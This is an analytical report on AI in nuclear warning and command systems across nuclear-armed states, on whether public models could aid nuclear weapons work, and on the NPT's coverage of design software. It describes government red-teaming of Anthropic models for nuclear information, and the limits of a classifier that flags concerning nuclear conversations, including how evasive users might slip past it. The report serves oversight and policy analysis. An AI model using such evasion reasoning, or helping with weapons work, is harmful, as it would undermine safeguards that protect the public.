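Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that attackers could extract sensitive information that companies have given to an AI model, and that the knowledge needed for power plants and for weapons is "analogous". That comparison is too broad for an ordinary reactor's licence application, which does not contain a weapon design and is often largely public. The concern is more serious for plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because their technology can produce weapons material directly. Running the model on the plant's own servers would keep the data away from the AI company, but the plant would still have to control who could query or copy the model.

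## What is known about each nuclear-armed state, and what stays hidden?

There is no good public evidence of a particular machine-learning model at work in any nuclear warning or command system outside the United States. Among the other nuclear-armed states, China has the most public material, mostly research papers and purchase orders with no stated link to nuclear forces. Russian officials and researchers have written about AI in the nuclear forces but named few systems. For Britain and France, analysts mostly infer what the governments might be doing, and even less information is available on India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

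### The best evidence for each state

The table grades the evidence by type. An official statement shows what a government wants people to believe. A budget or contract shows that someone ordered a product, but not that it works. A technical paper shows that researchers tried an idea. A press report is only as reliable as its sources, and an inference is an analyst's conclusion drawn from other facts. A dash means that English-language accounts give little or nothing specific, though the state may still have such a system.

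| State | Warning | Command | Targeting | Weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Trial of a filter for false missile tracks (official statement) | AI "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission, with no nuclear use named (official statement) | AI proposed conventional targets in Iran (press report) | OpenAI models on a classified computer (official statement) |
| Russia | Automatic detection, with staff judging whether a launch is real (official statement) | AI "likely" in nuclear command (inference) | Missile guidance listed as a field for AI (official statement) | – |
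| United Kingdom | Relies partly on US warning data, so US software could matter (inference) | Probably considering AI (inference) | – | Has to simulate weapons it can't test (inference) |
| France | – | Probably considering AI (inference) | – | Has to simulate weapons it can't test (inference) |
| China | Research on predicting the paths of hypersonic weapons (press report) | Decision-making software for the army, not the nuclear forces (contract) | AI on satellites that observe ships and bases (press report) | Machine-learning research (technical papers) |
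| India | – | – | AI used in a conventional conflict in 2025 (press report) | AI in missile production, not warhead design (official statement) |
| Pakistan | – | – | – | – |
| Israel | – | – | AI used to find conventional targets in Gaza (press report) | – |
| North Korea | – | – | – | – |

Only the US and Chinese rows have entries based on more than inference in every column, and several of those entries concern conventional forces.

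### Russia

Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, which operate its land-based nuclear missiles, have their own definition of military AI. According to Stefanovich, a Russian security researcher writing in about 2019, their encyclopaedia defines it as the study of models, systems and devices that "imitate human intellectual activity". The uses it lists include decision support, missile guidance and expert systems, which apply knowledge that people have written down. A Russian officer who says the missile forces use AI could therefore mean rule-based software. Stefanovich also wrote that elements of AI already supported management decisions about the nuclear forces, but didn't identify any such system.

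The research he describes is more modest. In 2015, Russian authors proposed an automated logistics system for mobile missile units. In 2018, others published a neural network that predicts how much longer a missile system's parts will last, which they had tested on air-conditioning equipment. Such a tool could help a country that keeps extending the lives of old missiles, but the test doesn't show that any missile unit adopted it.

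On early warning, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) quotes an account of a launch that Russian radars detected. The equipment established the launch, but staff made "the final decision on the validity of the launch" after analysing the missile's flight. According to Knowt's study notes on the paper, *Russian thinking on AI integration*, the commander of the missile forces calls the system for sending launch orders automated but not automatic, because it needs human input. The notes are second-hand evidence, but they fit what historians have found about Perimeter, the Soviet backup launch system.

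According to the paper, published by the European Leadership Network think tank, Russian writing on the subject comes from two groups that only occasionally overlap. Military authors discuss equipment, while international relations scholars discuss strategic stability. A reader who follows only the scholars could learn a lot about what Russia fears but very little about its systems.

Russia appears to have too few working missile-warning satellites, and better software can't make up for the missing ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2019) reported that most of the country's older warning satellites had reached or were nearing the end of their working lives, and that Russia had started to modernise the system. In December 2025, Podvig (2025) found that only one warning satellite appeared to be operational. Without more satellites, Russian officers would have to rely more on radars,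 which detect missiles later, and would often lack a second kind of sensor to check the radar data against.

Other evidence is about conventional forces or the future. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes Russia applying AI selectively to become more effective on the battlefield. The missile forces more than doubled their drone fleet in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia’s Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (2025), but drones that scout or carry supplies aren't used to decide whether to launch a missile. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military, writes in *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* that Russia is "likely" to apply AI to the command of its nuclear forces. This is a forecast and doesn't identify a working system.

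### China

China says it will never use nuclear weapons first. For decades, it was expected to absorb an attack and then retaliate, which would have left its leaders much more time than an American president has in Blair's timeline. The Pentagon's annual reports on China now describe a move towards launch on warning, which means firing after detecting incoming missiles but before they explode.

The best survey of the evidence on AI is Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It quotes a November 2025 Chinese government paper that lists "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response" among the capabilities China is building. Saalman also describes reports of a growing network of long-range radars and warning satellites. AI could help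 officers sort the sensor data quickly, but Saalman infers this from what the sensors will produce.

Launch on warning would make that speed valuable, but it would also make false alarms far more dangerous. China's policy allows it to retaliate against a real attack, but if it launched on a false warning, it would be using nuclear weapons first while believing it was keeping its promise not to.

In the most relevant technical work, researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which can turn in flight. CASIC, a state missile company, had begun work by 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars. Both projects could contribute to missile warning, but neither report shows that the software entered service.

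Some Chinese military AI contracts are less relevant to nuclear weapons than they appear. In 2020, the Strategic Support Force, then China's military branch for space and cyber operations, reportedly ordered an AI-based "early warning platform" meant to detect cyberattacks, not missiles. The army, which does not run China's nuclear missiles, also bought decision-making and modelling software from the company 4Paradigm.

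In 2022, a Chinese satellite equipped with AI tracked a US aircraft carrier, and details emerged in 2024 of another photographing a large US naval base. Such satellites could help China find targets, including for missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. But recognising ships in images is a different task from detecting the heat of a launch, so these cases provide little evidence about whether China uses AI in its launch-detection satellites.

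The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, has published machine learning research on subjects including chemical materials, three-dimensional images of particle clouds, and simulations of debris from very fast collisions. It also held a seminar on AI in materials science. The publications are the strongest evidence of AI at a nuclear weapons laboratory outside the United States, because the researchers describe their own work. They show skills that could be useful in weapons research, but not whether the laboratory uses a surrogate model to assess a warhead.

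Chinese academics also write about AI and nuclear strategy, often in response to American programmes. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give rivals more reliable information about each other. It also warned that US software might learn to find mobile missile launchers, which China relies on to survive a first strike. A government that fears this has a reason to launch sooner. These papers help explain why China might want faster warning, but they are not evidence of what it has built.

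### Britain and France

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports that Britain and France both stress human intervention in nuclear decisions. Public accounts of their programmes are much vaguer. The European Leadership Network (2025) states that all five nuclear-weapon states "are considering the integration of AI into their nuclear operations", but later says that a number of uses are "probably being considered". The more tentative wording better reflects how much outsiders know.

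Britain hosts one of the US early-warning radars and receives warnings from American satellites. A machine-learning model in the US system could therefore affect the warnings British leaders receive, even if Britain had not bought or tested it. France depends less on American data.

Britain and France have no land-based nuclear missiles, and both keep submarines at sea that would probably survive a first strike. Their leaders would have little reason to launch within minutes, so the case for automating warning or command is weaker than it is for the United States or Russia.

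There is stronger reason to think that Britain and France use AI in their weapons laboratories. Britain last tested a nuclear weapon in 1991 and France in 1996, so both now depend on simulations, as the US laboratories do. It would be surprising if neither used surrogate models, but this is only an inference from their reliance on simulations.

### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

In February 2025, the director of an Indian missile laboratory said the laboratory was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. India's Rafale fighters, which are also nuclear-capable, have a system that uses AI to process aerial images. Neither use affects how India would decide on a nuclear strike. Saalman notes that a 2022 Indian government report on a wide range of military AI products doesn't contain the word "nuclear".

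*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) reports that an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan, with a claimed accuracy of 94 per cent. That was a conventional operation. Pakistan has warned the UN that using AI in nuclear weapon systems could lead to miscalculation and accidents. This warning is evidence of its diplomatic position, but not of whether its own nuclear systems use AI.

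Israel used AI to generate targets in its conventional war in Gaza. It doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to explain how it commands them. Nazir and Imtiaz describe North Korea's decision-making as almost entirely unknown to outsiders. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI systems that shorten the time for decisions are "being built and deployed today across all nine nuclear-armed states".

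### How a guess becomes a fact

The same article shows how a cautious claim can come to sound more certain as people repeat it. Saalman cites a 2023 paper from the Indian think tank ORF for a claim about the Indian Navy's Integrated Platform Management System, which monitors and controls a ship's engines, electricity and damage control.

| Where the claim appears | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
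| Saalman, main text, February 2026 | The Navy "is thought to be incorporating AI" into the system for future warships, "including nuclear vessels" | |
| Saalman, summary | The Navy "factors AI into" the system | The doubt has gone |
| Nazir and Imtiaz on India, June 2026 | SIPRI's analysis "documents" the use of AI in "nuclear-capable warships" | A belief has become a documented fact, and the ships now sound nuclear-armed |
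| Nazir and Imtiaz on China | The same analysis documents "China’s integration of AI into warship management systems" | The country is different |

A "nuclear vessel" may be nuclear-powered without carrying nuclear weapons. Even if the original claim is true, it concerns software that helps run a ship, not decide on a nuclear strike. Saalman discusses the ship system under India, so Nazir and Imtiaz appear to have attributed an Indian example to China.

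This can happen without bad faith, because a summary has little room to express doubt and "documents" is a natural word for what a research institute does. But all three versions of the claim trace back to one sentence that begins with a guess, and a reader who saw them might mistake them for three pieces of evidence.

Saalman's summary also lists China's H-20 stealth bomber among the systems into which China "has integrated" AI functions, but the main text says only that the bomber "may have some level of AI inclusion". The most useful way to check such claims is to compare their verbs with those in the earliest source.

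### Why the record is so thin

Secrecy is the main reason the public record is incomplete, and much of it is justified. An attacker who knew which missile a warning model tended to miss could use that missile. Researchers who work on these systems can't publish their best results, so the open literature overrepresents early experiments, civilian examples and work by people with no access to the real equipment.

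Private companies add to the secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes that companies, not governments, now lead AI research. A company may treat its training data and test results as trade secrets, so even the military that buys a model may not know everything about it. Contracts are one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a military wants, but they rarely show what happened after delivery. Many of the Chinese contracts that Saalman lists are also old for this field, dating from 2020.

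The word "AI" causes confusion even among specialists because it can mean either rule-based software or machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that workshop participants broadly agreed that AI was already part of US nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signal processing. It explains that the United States uses "classic AI", its term for rule-based software, to combine warning data, and is "likely exploring" machine learning. The 2026 report says only that "AI is already integrated into components of NC3". Without the 2025 paper's explanation, many readers would think this meant something like a chatbot.

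Governments and companies also have reasons to exaggerate how advanced their AI is, such as impressing a rival, winning a larger budget or selling a product. Russia's Sarmat missile shows how wide the gap between an announcement and a working weapon can be. In February 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted only one confirmed successful launch and several failures, one of which destroyed a silo. It warned that testing would continue even if Vladimir Putin announced that year that the missile had entered service. Claims about software are harder to check because a failed program leaves no visible physical damage.

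A government may have reasons to hide a system that works, or to hide that it has none. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argue that competition encourages both the United States and China to keep AI's role in nuclear command opaque. But participants in the 2025 workshop warned that rivals may assume the worst when a government stays silent.

### What outsiders can't find out

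For any nuclear-armed state, outsiders generally can't find out:

- which learned models affect nuclear warning, planning or command, and who built them;
- what data the developers used for training, and how much of it came from simulated attacks;
- who tested the models, and whether the tests included jamming, false data and a tired crew;
- how often the models miss real events or raise false alarms;
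- how often officers overrule them, and how often the officers are right.

The US missile-track filter is a partial exception, since the Space Force published some results from its trial.

A published accuracy figure, such as the Indian officer's 94 per cent, can also mislead without the details behind it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system examines 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them missile launchers, and classifies 94 per cent of each group correctly. It would find 47 of the launchers but also flag 57 harmless vehicles, so more than half of its proposed targets would be wrong. Outsiders cannot tell whether the officer meant this kind of accuracy or something else, such as how close the weapons landed to their targets.

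### What governments could safely disclose

Some of these facts should stay secret. A list of the missiles that a model recognises poorly would be a guide for an attacker, and the training data could reveal what a country's satellites can see. Other facts would help outsiders without revealing how to defeat the system. A government could publish:

- its definition of AI, and which broad functions, such as warning or maintenance, include a learned model;
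- whether text from a language model can reach a nuclear commander, and whether it carries a label;
- whether its models stay fixed between approved updates;
- who tests them, how often, and for what kinds of failure;
- the number of serious errors each year, without technical details.

Even this list carries some risk, because a hacker who knew that a warning system included a machine-learning model might try harder to feed it false data. But a capable adversary would presumably attack the warning system anyway, and knowing the broad category would not show it how to get in. The Space Force has already published how many potential missile events its staff track each month and how many false ones its filter removed in a trial. Those figures are more detailed than most of the items on the list.

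Rivals might not believe a government's disclosures, and the government could leave out its most troubling system. But a false statement would be riskier than silence, because someone could later expose it.

It would also help to know which facts a rival most wants. The European Leadership Network proposes "fear-mapping", in which governments list what they fear most about AI and nuclear weapons, then work out how to prevent it. If China's main fear is that American software will find its mobile launchers, a detailed account of how the United States filters missile warnings would do little to reassure it.

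## Could a public AI model help someone to build a nuclear weapon?

A public AI model could probably help with some of the calculation, planning and engineering behind a nuclear weapon, but it can't supply the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that the weapon needs. There is no public evidence that anyone has come close to building one with a model's help. The US government has tested some models for this risk since 2024, but neither it nor the AI companies publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how much help today's models would give.

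### Four obstacles

Someone who wants a nuclear weapon has to get the material, work out a design, build the device and avoid detection long enough to finish.

Obtaining the nuclear material has been the main barrier to building a weapon since the first atomic bombs. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the form that weapons need, and it is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it takes an industrial plant. Plutonium requires a reactor to produce it and a plant that can separate it from highly radioactive fuel. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80 per cent of its money on the two sites that produced the material and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, which designed the bombs.

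| Obstacle | Small group | State programme | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Would have to steal or buy it | Can build plants over several years | Very little for a group, some plant engineering for a state |
| Design | Has few specialists or none | Can recruit and train specialists | Explains published physics and does calculations |
| Engineering | Lacks equipment and practice | Has factories and test sites | Helps with planning and finding faults |
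| Avoiding detection | Is exposed when it looks for material | Has large sites and unusual purchases to hide | Could reduce the staff needed, but also helps those who are looking |

Invented figures can show how the obstacles combine for a small group. Suppose the group has a 1 per cent chance of getting enough material, a 30 per cent chance of producing a workable design, a 20 per cent chance of building the device and a 20 per cent chance of escaping detection. Its overall chance of success is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 1 in 8,300. If AI doubled the chances of success in design and building, the overall chance would rise to about 1 in 2,100. Even if AI made success in both certain, the overall chance would be only 1 in 500, because the group would still have to get the material and stay hidden. A fourfold increase in the risk of a nuclear explosion would be serious, but guarding the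 material would limit the danger however good the models became.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, shows how hard the first step is. It had scientists and a lot of money, and it bought a sheep station in Australia partly in the hope of mining uranium, but it never came close to having a nuclear weapon.

For a state, AI would mainly change how long a programme takes. Suppose a government needs eight years to produce the material and four to design and build the device, and does both at once. If AI halved the time for the device, the programme would still take eight years. If AI saved a year on the plants that produce the material, the weapon would be ready a year sooner. A state would therefore gain most from help with ordinary industrial engineering, which is also the hardest kind for an AI company to recognise as dangerous.

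A government is also less likely to use a public chatbot for this work, because its questions would pass through a foreign company's computers. It could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Monitoring by AI companies is therefore more useful against individuals and small groups than against governments.

### What a student worked out in 1976

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to *AI "Born Secret"?* from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. Secrecy law would determine whether a model's answer could be legally secret in the same way.

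Nobody built Phillips's device, so the case doesn't show that it would have worked. Livermore had already run a more careful test between 1964 and 1967. The lab asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and its own experts judged the result credible.

Both cases suggest that secrecy about design stopped being a reliable barrier long before AI. They also suggest a limit on what a model can add, since good physicists could already do the design work without one. But the Livermore team had advanced training and took years, so a model might make more difference to people without that training, or help a trained person finish sooner.

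The best published evidence on this kind of help comes from biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes an exercise in which five teams with access to the model had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model.

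In separate tests on biological and chemical weapons, the same model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others used them in later steps. Such errors would be a serious problem for an amateur building a nuclear device, who would have few chances to test it and might not recognise a wrong number. The exercise also ended with a written plan, so it provides little evidence of the practical skill needed to carry one out.

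### Testing behind closed doors

AI companies can hire biologists to judge whether a model's answers about biology are dangerous, but the people best able to judge answers about nuclear weapons mostly work for governments and can't discuss what they know. NNSA therefore began testing Anthropic's models itself. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet and later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NNSA's experts tried to get dangerous information out of the models, a method called red-teaming. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model.

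In October 2024, President Biden ordered a broader effort in a national security memorandum. It gave the Department of Energy, acting mainly through NNSA, 120 days to seek a way to quickly test whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The tests could use Restricted Data, the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapon design. The memorandum also called for automated tests, a system for human red-teaming, and a secure way to bring open-weight models and companies' private models to the government's test facilities.

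The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. NNSA does not appear to have published a list of the models it has tested since, or said whether the full system exists.

Anthropic says in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it does not test its models for nuclear risks itself, that NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with it, and that it doesn't publish the results. There is a good reason for this secrecy, because publishing which answers were right would help people separate a model's good advice from its mistakes. But as a result, outsiders don't know whether newer models are more dangerous than those of 2024, or whether any result has led Anthropic to delay a release.

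### How nuclear risk left Anthropic's list of thresholds

AI companies publish frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they watch for and the protections each would require. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy set joint thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Opus 4.6 system card describes two of them. A model would reach the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. It would reach the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by speeding up existing work or designing a new weapon. For both, Anthropic concentrated on biology in practice.

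Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Its first report under the new version, *Risk Report* (2026), covers four kinds of catastrophic risk: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. None is specifically nuclear. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions "weapons development" as one field in which automated research could upset the balance of power, but says the company's tests will focus on AI research for now. The September system card has sections on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, but none on nuclear weapons.

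This doesn't mean that Anthropic now permits nuclear weapons work, since its policy says that separate rules for users address risks outside the framework. The company may have judged nuclear weapons less urgent than biological ones because the material is scarce, which would be defensible. But a threshold commits a company to look for a particular danger, and without one the public has less reason to expect information about that danger.

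The other two leading American developers have treated the risk differently. OpenAI tested its o1 models on unclassified nuclear questions in 2024 and concluded that they couldn't meaningfully help to develop a weapon, but said that its lack of access to classified information limited the test. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risk a subject for research and set no formal threshold for it. Google DeepMind kept a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its September 2025 framework. Both companies have since released far stronger models, so the 2024 result doesn't show what a current model could do.

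### Did testing survive the break with Washington?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Agencies already using the company's products, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. Exchange Monitor reported that Anthropic had insisted on limits on autonomous weapons, both nuclear and conventional. An NNSA spokesperson told the publication that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses" of Anthropic's technology.

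There is no public statement of what the review decided about testing AI models for nuclear risks. The order was about using Anthropic's products. Testing a model for dangers is arguably different from using it, but NNSA would still have to run the model to do so.

Other kinds of testing continued. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes how Anthropic and US agencies cooperated on cybersecurity tests. It also reports that Trump signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. By August the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying and codes, had a key role in this programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director didn't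 name the companies taking part.

So the break did not end all government testing of Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether NNSA still examines them for nuclear risks, or whether the new programme includes nuclear questions.

### A filter for nuclear conversations

The most visible product of the partnership is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless, much as an email filter looks for spam. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on it that August. The sorting is difficult because students, reactor engineers, doctors and historians all have good reasons to ask about nuclear physics.

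After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish possible weapons work from talk about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list so that it could be shared outside the government. Anthropic used it to build a classifier and generated test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts, and Anthropic made them up to protect its users' privacy. NNSA checked that the classifier's results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic used NNSA's comments to improve the classifier.

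Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. It doesn't give the number of prompts of each kind, but the split can be estimated from these percentages. With no false alarms, every error was a missed concerning prompt, so the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts that the classifier missed made up 3.8 per cent of the whole test. Concerning prompts were therefore about 73 per cent of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a test of 300, that is about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

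Eighty prompts is a small sample for measuring false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 per cent, the usual statistical threshold, when p exceeds about 3 ÷ n.

| Harmless prompts tested, with no false alarms | Highest rate consistent with the result | Wrong flags per million harmless conversations at that rate |
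|---|---|---|
| 80 | about 3.7% | 37,000 |
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 37,000 figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it applies only to conversations like the harmless prompts in the test. Most people ask a chatbot about other things, and a request for a recipe is much less likely to set off a nuclear filter than a question about enrichment.

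The classifier has produced false positives in real use. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second program, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless.

That second step matters because real attempts are presumably very rare, so most flags could be wrong even with a low false-alarm rate, as with missile warnings. For example, if ten of every million nuclear conversations were concerning and the false-alarm rate were 0.1 per cent, about 99 per cent of the flags would be wrong. In this setting, however, a false alarm leads only to some extra review or a frustrated user.

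The detection rate is better supported. The test included about 220 concerning prompts, so its result is consistent with a true rate of roughly 91 to 97 per cent for prompts of that kind. A weapons project would also take many conversations, giving the classifier several chances to detect it. If the classifier missed 5.2 per cent of these conversations and the misses were independent, it would miss three in a row about once in 7,000 attempts. The misses are unlikely to be independent, however, because one person's questions tend to resemble each other. Someone hiding their purpose may also write very differently from the people who wrote the test prompts.

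Anthropic says the classifier flagged prompts from the company's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the prompts were deliberately concerning, so they may have been easier to recognise than those in a careful attempt.

The classifier's coverage is a bigger limitation than its accuracy. In 2025, it was experimental and monitored an unstated percentage of Claude's traffic. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through an industry group, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those companies could easily adopt the tool. There is no public count of how many have. The classifier also can't protect an open-weight model unless whoever runs the model installs it.

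### "Security theater"?

In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article (Gault, 2025), Heidy Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help to build a bomb a magic trick and "security theater". Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and co-wrote the critique of AI in reactor licensing. According to the institute's summary of her reasoning, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

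This objection is partly right. If NNSA tested a model and got nothing dangerous out of it, the model may have lacked the knowledge, in which case the test didn't measure how well its safeguards worked. A company could still present the result as a success for its safeguards. Readers who are told only that testing took place can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model lacked the knowledge.

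But a model doesn't need secrets to be useful. Phillips and the Livermore physicists worked from public sources, and a model is trained on far more of them than a student could read. It can also derive results that are not in its training data, which makes a missing fact less of a protection. The objection has become weaker since 2025 because the leading models of late 2026 can do research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers nobody has published.

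Designing a weapon takes more than physics calculations, though. Some of what the weapons laboratories know comes from explosive tests and decades of work with unusual materials, and a model can't derive all of that from theory. Problems in a physics test are also clearly stated and have correct answers, while a weapons designer has to decide which problems to solve and find out whether the answers hold for a real device. Models' progress in physics is therefore a good reason to repeat the nuclear-risk tests on each new model, but it doesn't prove that the models would fail them.

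The classifier could also be useful even if a model knew nothing dangerous. A person who repeatedly asks for help building a bomb has revealed an intention, and the company could close the account or alert the authorities.

Khlaaf also objects that such partnerships give private companies access to sensitive national security data. The arrangement with Anthropic limits this risk, because NNSA wrote the list of warning signs for outsiders to use and returns only general results. Readers could still infer from the list some of what NNSA considers important, so it would need protection.

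Her concern applies more strongly to companies that supply computing for weapons work itself. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing environment for secret information, including Restricted Data, in collaboration with Amazon Web Services. Storing data on a company's system doesn't necessarily let its staff read the data or train a model on them. But if a company did train a model on Restricted Data, Khlaaf's first objection would not apply to that model, because its training data would include secrets. Anyone who stole or copied the model might then obtain knowledge that a public model lacks.

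## Do the NPT and inspections cover weapons-design software?

The NPT probably bars a state without nuclear weapons from using software to design a weapon it intends to build. But the treaty does not mention software or design, and inspectors' routine rights depend on nuclear material, not on computing. The clearest international ban on simulating nuclear weapons was in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which is effectively no longer in force.

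### What the treaty covers

In Article I of the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article II bars all other members from manufacturing or otherwise acquiring them, and from seeking or receiving help in manufacturing them. Article III safeguards apply to the nuclear material in these members' peaceful activities.

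Some gaps in this wording are not specific to software. The promise not to assist binds only the five nuclear-weapon states, so a member without nuclear weapons could sell design software to another without breaking Article I, although the buyer would probably break Article II. The promise also covers only help to states, so one of the five could help a terrorist group design a bomb without breaking the assistance clause. Articles I to III also do not restrict how the five design their own weapons, including the use of AI at the US laboratories.

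### When does "manufacture" begin?

The NPT does not define "manufacture". On a narrow reading, the word means making physical objects, so a simulation would not count. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons gives this reading some support, because it forbids states to "develop" as well as "manufacture" them. On a broader reading, manufacture begins when a state starts work aimed at producing a weapon.

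The United States adopted a broad reading before the treaty entered into force. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that facts showing an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). His two examples were building a prototype and producing components that could be relevant only to such a device. He added that other activities might also count and that a complete definition was impossible. The State Department cited his testimony in 2005 in arguing that Iran had violated Article II. Not all experts accept that a state's apparent intentions can settle the question.

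Even specialists' summaries of the NPT can differ from its text. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) write in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* that the treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from "developing" nuclear weapons, but Article II does not contain that word.

Foster's test suits software better than the narrow reading does. Suppose two governments run the same simulation of a nuclear explosion. One wants to learn to recognise a foreign test, and the other has ordered its engineers to build a prototype. Only the second is working towards a weapon, but this is hard to prove because the evidence would be in orders, budgets and staff lists, not in the code. The treaty also has no procedure for deciding that a member has broken it, so governments can disagree indefinitely about what "manufacture" means.

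### Could offering an AI model count as assistance?

Suppose an American company sells access to a general AI model worldwide, and engineers in another country's secret weapons programme use it. No government or court appears to have said whether the United States would then have "assisted" the programme.

The words "in any way" are broad, and the clause does not mention intent. But the clause concerns help to manufacture or acquire a weapon, which implies some connection between the help and the weapon. If no connection were required, exporting ordinary computers or physics textbooks would also be a violation. Article IV also commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful uses. The treaty binds governments, not companies. Under general international law, a company's acts usually count as the state's only if the state directs or controls them.

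Selling a general model is therefore very unlikely to break Article I. A government that gave a foreign weapons programme a model trained on its own warhead data would have almost no defence against a charge of breaking it. It is harder to judge a government that learns a weapons programme is using a domestic company's model and does nothing. The government could order the company to close the account, and the longer it refused to act, the more its refusal would look like assistance. It could not cut off access this way if the programme had downloaded an open-weight model.

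### What a state has to declare

NPT members without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it, and inspectors check the declaration. According to Maletta and colleagues, 182 states had such an agreement at the end of 2024, and 142 of them also had an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. The IAEA introduced the Protocol in 1997 after failing to detect most of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

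The IAEA's model text for the Protocol requires a state to describe government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium, making fuel, running reactors and separating plutonium. The definition of this research excludes theoretical and basic scientific work, and it does not list weapon design. A separate annex covers certain kinds of manufacturing. Its drafters chose chokepoints in the fuel cycle, according to *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

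The table applies these rules to four invented cases.

| Does the state have to declare it? | Safeguards agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A store of enriched uranium | Yes | Yes |
| A factory that assembles centrifuges but holds no uranium | Not normally | Yes |
| A state-funded neural network for improving an enrichment process | Not normally | Probably, as fuel-cycle research |
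| A computer that simulates nuclear weapons | No | Not listed |

A state might therefore have to report AI that makes enrichment more efficient, but not AI that simulates a bomb. In 2005, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, explained the focus on material: "if a country is denied the nuclear material, they cannot have a weapon."

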